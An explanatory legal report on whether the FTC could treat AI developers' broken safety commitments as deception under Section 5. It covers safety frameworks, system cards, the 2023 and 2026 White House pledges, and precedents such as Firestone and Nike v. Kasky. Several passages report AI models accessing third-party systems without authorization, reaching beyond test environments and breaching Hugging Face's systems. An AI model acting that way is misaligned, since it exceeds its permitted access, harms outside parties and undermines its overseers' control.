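# FTC deception authority over AI developers' public safety claims

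## The FTC, Section 5 and the safety promises AI developers publish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers and competition. Most of its consumer work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The ban is general, so it applies to a company that sells access to a chatbot just as it applies to one that sells mattresses. In a proposed policy statement published in July 2026, the agency took the position that AI products have no exemption, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

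Leading AI developers publish a good deal about how they keep their systems safe, including which dangers they test for, what they will do if a test goes badly, and who outside the company checks the work. In this report, a safety commitment is any public statement of this kind. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to keep these commitments. Section 5 might still partly serve that purpose, because a company that tells its customers one thing and does another may be deceiving them.

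### How a case moves through the agency

An FTC case usually starts with an investigation, in which staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection gather evidence with a civil investigative demand (CID), a subpoena-like order for documents, written answers or testimony. These investigations are generally non-public, though the FTC may confirm one if the target has already disclosed it or if the commissioners think the public interest warrants it (FTC, 2025). A company that objects to a CID can petition the full Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the CID.

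The commissioners themselves decide whether to charge a company. They may issue a complaint, the document that sets out the charges, once they have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law or is breaking it, a much lower standard than proof. A company can settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it gives up its right to court review but need not admit liability. The FTC then takes public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the consent order final.

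If a company contests the case, FTC staff can argue it before an administrative law judge within the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can instead ask a federal district court for an injunction, but the provision that authorizes such suits has not allowed it to recover money for consumers since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

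A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine. The exceptions are breaches of a specific FTC rule and practices that a company knew the FTC had already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. The FTC can also sue for consumer redress after winning an administrative order, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If a company violates an order that already binds it, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC monitors compliance with all its orders. For an AI developer with no earlier order against it, the main thing at stake in a first case is therefore what the order would require it to do. For years afterwards, violating those requirements could bring penalties.

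### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 bans deception and unfairness separately, and the FTC can charge either or both. The test for deception comes from the agency's own 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. It has three parts:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out, or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The consumer it is likely to mislead is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
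3. The representation, omission or practice is material. In the words of the FTC (2016), restating the 1983 test, it "would likely affect the consumer's conduct or decisions" regarding a product.

Because the standard is "likely to mislead", the FTC does not have to show that any customer believed the claim, that anyone was harmed, or that the company meant to deceive. The company must also have had a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation.

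Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute, at Section 5(n). A practice is unfair, even if it involves no false statement, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Take an electric space heater. The manufacturer prints on the box that the heater switches itself off if it tips over, and it doesn't. That is deception: the claim is false, a reasonable buyer would believe it, and people with small children or dogs choose heaters on exactly this point. It is deception even if no heater has yet started a fire. Now take a heater whose maker promises nothing about safety at all, but whose wiring overheats inside the casing. A buyer cannot see the fault, the burns are serious, and a cheap fuse would have prevented them. That is a case for unfairness. (Silence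 can deceive too, since the 1983 test covers omissions, but the FTC would have to show that the silence left reasonable buyers believing something false.)

A deception case requires a statement, so a developer that makes many safety promises is more exposed to one than a rival that takes the same risks but promises nothing. An unfairness case doesn't depend on what the developer promised, but the FTC must show that a practice caused or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. When the danger is that a model might one day help somebody build a weapon, this could be much harder than showing that the developer skipped a test it had said it would run.

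The FTC's July 2026 proposal applies the deception test to how companies steer their AI systems' answers. As Reed Smith summarizes it, the agency's theory is that users reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful and accurate answers, so a company that steers its system toward other objectives without clear disclosure is likely to deceive them. That expectation comes mostly from how companies market AI in general. A case about a broken safety commitment would be more conventional, because it would compare a particular company's statements with its conduct.

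### Which developers the Act covers

The FTC has authority over persons, partnerships and corporations whose business affects commerce, except banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers such as telephone companies. Section 5 also covers developers based abroad when their acts in foreign commerce cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve material conduct there.

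The limit that looks most relevant to AI is the one involving nonprofits. Section 4 of the Act defines a corporation as a body "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members". This definition excludes a genuine charity but may include a nonprofit that exists to serve profit-making members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the Act covered a nonprofit professional association because it gave its dentist members substantial economic benefits.

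OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, but since October 2025 its business has been in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, a public benefit corporation is, despite its name, a for-profit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, and it can pay its investors. On the wording of Section 4, such a company carries on business for its own profit, even if a charity controls it.

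A promise made only by the foundation would be harder for the FTC to act on, because OpenAI could argue that the foundation is a charity and outside the Act. The FTC would presumably reply that the public benefit corporation sells the product and relied on the promise in selling it. Whether it did would be a question of fact about how the two bodies worked together. Most published safety commitments don't raise this problem, because the company that sells the model also publishes them.

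### The kinds of safety commitment

The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024), companies there agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and to publish a framework in time for a summit in France in February 2025. They also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) also commits them to monitor whether safeguards are adequate and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.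 Since January 2026, a California statute has required the largest developers to publish a framework.

A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card mostly describes what the developer has already done, while a framework mostly describes what the developer will do under certain conditions. A system card's statement that "outside experts tested this model for two weeks" is therefore true or false on the day of publication.

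Usage policies and privacy policies concern customers more directly. A usage policy mainly sets rules for users, such as a ban on seeking help with weapons, but developers often add that they monitor for violations and act on them, which is a claim about the developer. A privacy policy describes what happens to users' conversations and data. Marketing pages are the statements buyers are most likely to see, and their language tends to be the loosest.

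Executives make safety commitments in interviews. On the day of the September 2026 White House meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report the remark in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, along with the news that OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A remark in an interview can be a representation under Section 5, just as a printed policy can, but whether a customer would rely on it is a separate question.

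Companies also make joint pledges, usually hosted by a government. Two that the White House hosted are especially relevant here because several developers agreed to the same wording.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House published the full text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Some of the commitments require the companies to do much more than others.

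The more concrete commitments included internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for all major public releases of new models within scope. The testing was to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, and models' ability to control physical systems and copy themselves. The companies also committed to publish a report with each significant new release, covering safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They agreed to limit staff access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), offer bounties or similar rewards to outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and share information on risks with each other and with governments. They also made vaguer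 promises to prioritize research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, and a breach of the latter would be hard to prove.

Whether the promises still bind in any sense depends partly on their duration and scope. The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments have no expiry date, and no federal statute has replaced them. Their scope is less clear, because commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is in scope, but if it moves with the frontier, a developer could say that a model slightly behind the best on the market was never covered.

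O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the voluntary commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, described security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The administration also promised in it to "remind these companies of their responsibilities".

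### The accord of 29 September 2026

The second pledge is shorter and narrower. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined in 2023, did not sign.

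The text, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, opens with the belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

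- "robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team to make sure the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working
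- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors

The clause about hacking followed recent incidents at several AI developers. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing third-party systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

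In the same document, the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. For now the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism and noted that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or promised them before.

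The pledge gained deadlines in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each of the six companies is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

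The accord is firmer than the 2023 text about outside checking but weaker on disclosure. The 2023 signatories promised to publish their test results. Under the four layers, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and no layer requires the company to show them to anyone else. An outsider could learn that a company missed the deadline for hiring an auditor but might never learn that the auditor found the controls broken.

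A deception case against a company also needs a representation that the company made or adopted. The executives signed the accord itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, repeated part of it to reporters that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The December deadlines are less clearly the companies' own statements. An administration official and a White House account on X made them public, so the FTC would probably want to find a company confirming them in its own words. That confirmation might be easy to find, because Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, and he attended the meeting.

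### The question and the open investigation

If a developer publishes a safety commitment and does not keep it, could the FTC charge the developer with deception? And would the resulting order require the developer to run a safety program and submit it to independent assessment, meaning periodic review by an outside assessor?

On 30 September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks from their products. Ruberry (2026), in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, said the aim was to gauge risks to consumers. Neither description mentions broken promises, and both would fit an unfairness case at least as well as a deception case. But Ferguson was reportedly preparing CIDs that would require AI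 executives to hand over documents and testify about the safety of their models, and the FTC could compare that evidence with what the companies had published.

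## Finding a safety statement that can be tested

A deception case would have to start from a plain sentence the developer has published about what it does or will do, which FTC staff can then compare with its conduct. Safety frameworks usually contain some sentences like this, but much of a typical framework would make a poor basis for a complaint, because developers use these documents to explain their thinking and tend to hedge about the future.

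Whether a statement can support a deception charge depends on how the developer conveys it and what it is about. A developer can make a claim outright, imply it, or mislead by leaving something out. The claim may describe a present practice, promise future conduct, predict outcomes, or just praise the company.

### Express claims, implied claims and omissions

An express claim is one the company states directly. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) explained that the wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, so the agency needs no evidence of how readers understood it. For an implied claim, the FTC has to determine what a reasonable reader would take from the document as a whole. It can sometimes do this from the wording alone, but at other times it needs outside evidence, such as a survey. If reasonable readers could understand a statement in two ways and one of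 them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

The FTC judges a statement from the viewpoint of its main audience. It would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by how doctors, who know more than patients, would understand it. A bank's security team choosing a model would read a safety framework more closely than a student with a free account. That helps the FTC, since the team may have read the promise, but it also helps the developer, since the team will have noticed the qualifications.

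Leaving out information can be deceptive if it misleads people, but not if the information would merely have been useful. In a January 2024 post about AI companies, FTC staff cited a photo app whose maker told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. The maker didn't say that this was true only for users in some places. A developer might similarly mislead people by reporting that outside experts tested its model without saying that they tested an earlier version.

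### Practices, promises and forecasts

Descriptions of present practice, which make up most of a system card, are the easiest to check. Promises are harder in principle, because a company may break a promise it meant to keep, and such a promise was arguably honest when the company made it.

The FTC still brings deception cases over broken promises, including many of its privacy cases. Its 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. When Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail, the FTC charged that Google had told Gmail users it would use their information only to provide email. The FTC compared that promise with Google's conduct, and the charge did not depend on whether Google had planned to break its word.

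This makes sense for promises about how a service runs. Customers take statements like "we will not share your data" or "we test every model before release" as descriptions of the product for as long as they stay on the website. That is less clearly true of a promise about what the company will do if a model turns out, some years from now, to be extremely dangerous. If the developer breaks that promise, the FTC may have to argue that the company never intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could.

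A stated plan is weaker still. In a draft framework published in February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The company missed the deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). But to call the sentence deceptive, the FTC would need to show that xAI had no such plan in February. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, similarly stated an aim to put the framework into effect by early 2025.

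Under the 1983 statement, the FTC generally does not bring charges over forecasts and other opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It can bring charges if the company does not honestly hold the opinion, misrepresents the basis for it, or words it so that people reasonably take it as fact.

That matters for system cards, where developers often publish judgments about what a model cannot do. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added, as it had in the model's system card, that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Readers learn both the judgment and how uncertain it is, so the FTC would have little to object to even if the judgment later proved wrong. The FTC would have more to object to if a company said a model did not cross the threshold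 when its own evaluators had concluded that it did.

### Puffery and the "Safe Tire"

Puffery is praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally does not pursue it. But context can turn praise into a claim. A company once called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase, used alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior.

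The closest precedent for AI safety claims is about tires. From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone ran advertisements for "The Safe Tire", telling readers they would get a safe tire however little they paid. It also described its inspections and tests. Firestone and the FTC agreed that the company had used the best testing and quality control known to the industry, and that no such methods could guarantee a tire free of defects. The FTC ruled that the unqualified claim was deceptive, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the ruling in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973).

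The judges acknowledged that the advertisement "indulges in some puffing". But in Firestone's own survey, 15.3% of tire buyers took it to mean that every tire was free of defects, or safe no matter how they used it. The court found it hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the public. The FTC adopted its present test ten years later, in its 1983 statement, so the percentages may not carry over exactly. But under that test, a company can still be liable if only one of several reasonable readings of its claim is misleading.

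Best efforts were therefore no defense to an absolute claim. An AI developer that called its model "safe" on a sales page without qualification would be taking the same risk as Firestone, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. More careful wording could also be risky. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, described containing models in sandboxed environments, meaning sealed-off computer systems, during research. If a model escapes, OpenAI can say that it did use sandboxes, but the FTC could reply that people who read "contain" expect the containment to work. Whether the claim was deceptive would depend on what OpenAI disclosed alongside it about the limits of its sandboxes.

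The same ruling covered another advertisement, which claimed that a wide Firestone tire would "stop 25% quicker". The company had run one set of ten comparisons, at 15 miles per hour on smooth wet concrete, and the wide tire had stopped in about 30% less distance on average. The judges were "by no means sure" that the claim was false, but they upheld the FTC because a test on one surface could not support a claim about roads in general. A developer would have much the same problem if it tested only in English whether its model refuses questions about weapons, and then announced that the model refuses them.

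### Eight statements from AI developers

Three developers' documents contain examples of most of these kinds of statement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 has the most detailed promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with more general language. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework about its legal obligations. The xAI examples come from its frameworks dated August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

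| Statement | Kind | Could it support a deception charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Express promise with a date | Yes. Anyone could see a missed deadline. |
| Anthropic: safety goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Stated aim | Not for missing a goal. Hiding the miss would be different, because Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. |
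| Anthropic: "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk | Forecast, close to puffery | Only if Anthropic did not expect it. |
| OpenAI: "We build for safety at every step" | Puffery when read alone | Probably not, unless the text around it made it specific. |
| OpenAI: "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" | Present practice, without details | Possibly, if the FTC could show that no such practice existed. |
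| xAI, August 2025: procedures it "may utilize" | No promise | No, unless the document as a whole implied that xAI was using them. |
| xAI, December 2025: the framework "complies with" California's AI transparency statute | Express claim about a document | Yes, if the framework lacked something the statute requires. |
| xAI, June 2026: "we continuously evaluate" whether new kinds of risk meet its thresholds | Present practice | Yes, if nobody at xAI was doing so. |

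The change in xAI's wording matters for a deception case. A company that says it "may" use a procedure can skip it without contradicting itself. Once the company says that it evaluates risks continuously, the FTC can ask who does the evaluations and request the records.

Anthropic's policy makes some very precise promises, such as sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These would be fairly easy to check with access to the company's records, but probably few customers choose Claude because of how many employees receive a report. Customers probably care more about whether the safeguards work, and the policy qualifies its statements about that. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet its recommended standard for protections against help with chemical and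 biological weapons, but that it "cannot make guarantees".

Anthropic also promises that when it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. The FTC would have to show both that the company departed from the description and that it did not report the change.

### When the promise depends on a threshold

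Many of the most important commitments in safety frameworks apply only if a model reaches a certain level of danger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability. Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, of February 2025, had a similar rule for stopping development of a model at its highest risk level. Until a model reaches the specified level, the commitment doesn't require the developer to do anything, so the FTC can't test whether the developer has kept it. The developer also usually decides whether a model has reached that level.

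One such condition has now been met. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because OpenAI has said this itself, the FTC would not have to prove that the threshold applied. It could start by asking whether OpenAI had the promised safeguards in place while developing Astra.

There might still be a dispute about when OpenAI's duty began. OpenAI had said in August that Astra might have reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the model may have had the capability for some time before anyone measured it. OpenAI could argue that its duty began when it determined that Astra had reached the threshold. An ordinary reader of "safeguards during development" might well think the duty began earlier, especially if the company had put off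 the tests.

One promise in Anthropic's policy depends even more on the company's own view. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To show a breach, the FTC would need internal documents showing that the company's leaders believed they had a significant lead and continued development or deployment without that argument.

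### Revision clauses and dropped commitments

Almost every developer warns that its framework will change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists plans for updates among the features that many of these policies share. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", and Microsoft expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "significantly over time".

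Even if a policy says it may change, readers will reasonably assume that the company follows the current version, so the right to revise a policy doesn't excuse ignoring it. If a developer breaks a promise in March and deletes it in April, the statement was still false in March. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Nobody would bring a case over a three-day delay that the company itself reported, but the longer interval could excuse only later evaluations.

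The FTC could also argue that few readers notice a revision clause. Under the 1983 statement, fine print and pro forma disclaimers may fail to correct a misleading message. Some evidence suggests that readers took Anthropic's earlier policy as firmer than it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 rewrite that refers to Anthropic as "we", points out that the company could always revise the policy but concedes that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the policy was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the earlier text clearly unconditional. However, these are close readers of AI policy, and the FTC would need to show what customers thought.

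Openly dropping a commitment before it comes due is much harder to challenge as deceptive. OpenAI used to say it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but it removed that line in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If the condition never arose while the old promise stood, and the company announced the change, it is difficult to find a false statement.

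The timing can still look bad. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of its models, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Eight days later Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It published the change and its reasons, so customers who bought access to Opus 4 could read the narrower standard.

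The best argument against a company that drops a promise comes from privacy law. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments", in the words of Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024). The FTC reached its first settlement of this kind in 2004 with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to rent out customers' data, but did so anyway and then rewrote its policy. According to Mondaq, the settlement required the company to stop sharing the data, give up what it had earned from it, and stop applying policy changes retroactively.

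The comparison is limited because a customer who handed over personal data under the old policy can't take it back, while a chatbot subscriber who dislikes a new safety policy can usually cancel. A hospital that signed a three-year contract, or a software company that built its product around one model, is more like Gateway's customers. The FTC would have a stronger case if a developer kept advertising a promise it had already decided to drop, because the promise would then misrepresent what the company intended at the time.

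For any of these arguments, staff would need the version in force on the day of the conduct. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra's test results and after another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A new version would not change what OpenAI had promised while the old one was in force. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes, so an unannounced edit would also break that commitment.

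### Pledges and voluntary codes

Joint pledges raise a further difficulty, because the company may never have addressed its customers directly. Four days after the White House announced the July 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye disputed claims that they were unenforceable. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that senior officials of the seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and that at least some of the companies had then repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a broken promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles, whether it appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum.

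Kelley Drye's post conceded that many of the commitments were vague or about the future. It singled out two as already actionable: internal and external testing for the listed risks, and public reporting of models' capabilities and limitations. For the vaguer ones, it relied on the rule that the FTC looks at the overall message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". That rule can also help a developer, because an ordinary consumer may not take anything definite from a promise full of words like "prioritizing".

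The closest case involves Google and a code of conduct for online advertisers. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of getting around a default setting in Apple's Safari browser to place tracking cookies, small files that record a person's browsing, after telling Safari users that the setting would block them. The third count of the *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, concerned a separate statement on Google's website that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to explain what data they collect and how they use it. The government argued that this statement amounted to a claim that Google followed the code, and that the claim was false because Google had not disclosed what it was doing in Safari.

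If that reasoning is right, a developer that advertises its signature on an AI safety pledge may also be claiming to keep the pledge. But the government charged Google with breaching its 2011 consent order over Buzz, not with a new violation of Section 5. That order specifically barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy, security or other compliance programs. Google paid $22.5 million to settle all three counts without admitting liability, as the FTC announced, so the argument about the code never went to trial.

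The FTC has used Section 5 itself against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Kelley Drye cites numerous cases, including final orders against 14 companies in June 2014. Those companies had claimed to hold current certifications but didn't, and the FTC could check their claims against a list. No such list exists for the White House pledges, so the FTC would have to decide what a pledge's wording requires and then show that the developer fell short. Such a case would be closer to the Google count than to the cases about lapsed certifications.

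In the January 2024 post, FTC staff wrote that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", and gave promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces as examples. These customers include businesses, such as hotels and banks, that build a developer's model into their own services. The post does not have the force of law, and nearly all of it is about data and privacy. Its warning concerns commitments to customers, so it would not cover every pledge made to a government. It would fit best if the developer had put the pledge in its sales material or repeated it to business buyers.

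### Commercial speech or policy debate

A developer could also object that the First Amendment protects its safety framework as part of a public debate about AI. Commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a product or service, gets no First Amendment protection if it is false or misleading. Speech on public questions gets strong protection, partly because people would hesitate to join a debate if any mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The FTC accepts that its authority over deceptive advertising is limited to commercial speech.

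The leading dispute over statements of this kind is *Nike v. Kasky*. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of buying shoes from factories that mistreated their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the state's consumer protection laws, arguing that some of the replies were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the replies were commercial speech. The court reasoned that Nike was a commercial speaker, that its audience included potential customers, and that it was making factual statements about its own business in order to sell its products.

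The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the dismissal, described Nike's statements as a blend of commercial speech, noncommercial speech and debate on a public issue. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and thought the First Amendment probably barred Kasky's suit. Nike and Kasky then settled, so the ruling stands in California but does not resolve the question for the FTC.

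Developers have good grounds for an argument like Nike's. Anthropic devotes much of its policy to what governments and other companies should do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs, and gives some guidelines of its own. Many of the risks, such as terrorists building a biological weapon, threaten the public more than the paying customer, much as Nike's factory conditions didn't affect how its shoes fitted. A developer could add that publishing a framework is hardly a sales technique now that California requires it.

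But a claim that a company tested its model before selling it is about the product, which makes it more commercial than Nike's claims about its suppliers' workers. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a condom maker's pamphlets were commercial speech even though they discussed venereal disease and family planning, and it warned that advertisers could not protect false product information by adding references to public issues. The FTC's own precedent is its 1988 decision that even an R.J. Reynolds newspaper essay on what a major study showed about smoking and heart disease could be commercial speech. The agency considered factors such as whether the essay discussed a specific product and its attributes, whether the company had paid to place it, and whether the company's motive was economic.

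Breyer's dissent also gives limited help to a developer facing the FTC, because one of his main worries was that California let any private person sue, including an ideological opponent who had lost nothing. He contrasted such plaintiffs with public enforcement agencies, which have legal and practical reasons to focus on economic harm.

A court would probably look at each statement and where it appeared. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are part of a policy debate, and the FTC should not pursue them. A sentence about the company's own testing is harder to classify if it appears only in a long policy document, but it looks much more like commercial speech once the sales team copies it onto a page for business customers.

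### An invented example

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, sells chatbot subscriptions and access to the underlying model. In its safety framework and on its page for business customers, Larkfield states, "we complete dangerous-capability tests before every frontier release and publish the results". A note at the end of the framework adds that Larkfield may revise the policy.

The sentence makes two express claims about present practice, one about testing and one about publication, and "every" allows no exceptions. Customers can check whether Larkfield published any results, but not when the tests finished or whether the company tested the version it released. Larkfield could argue about the word "frontier", for instance by calling a new model a minor update that needed no tests. The FTC would then ask what a reasonable business customer would have understood, and how Larkfield had advertised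 the model when it came out.

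## Proving the statement false or unsupported

FTC staff can argue that a statement is false, which requires comparing it with what the company did. They can also argue that the company had no reasonable basis for the statement, which requires examining the evidence the company had when it made it. A company can lose on the second argument even if its claim later turns out to be true. Staff can make both arguments about the same statement, and the FTC has the burden of proof on each.

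A falsity theory suits promises about conduct, such as finishing a test before launch, because whether the developer kept the promise is a matter of fact. A lack-of-substantiation theory suits claims about results, such as the performance claims in the FTC's cases against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado over their AI products. If a developer announces that its model won't help anyone make a weapon, the FTC may struggle to prove the claim false, but it can ask for the tests that support it.

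Evidence that a claim was false comes mostly from ordinary business records, such as launch dates, time stamps on test runs, contracts with outside testers and messages between employees. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC noted that the timing of evidence matters only when the charge is lack of substantiation. A test from August could therefore show that a claim made in May was false, or help the developer show that it was true.

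### The Pfizer factors

The substantiation rule comes from a 1972 FTC decision about Pfizer's ads for a treatment for minor burns and sunburn. The FTC warned that a claim made without a reasonable basis would violate Section 5 even if it was true, as *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law note on the decision, explains. The agency thought it unfair to make buyers take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021).

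The 1984 statement explains why this can also be deception. When a company makes an objective claim, customers assume it has evidence. If it has none, it has misled them about having evidence, even if the claim is true.

A company that says how much evidence it has ("tests prove") must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC decides how much is reasonable by weighing six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors. Suppose a developer's sales page states that its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons:

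- The type of claim: this one is specific and concerns safety, so the FTC would expect more evidence than for a claim about, say, writing style.
- The product: a customer can't inspect a model and would have trouble testing it for this danger.
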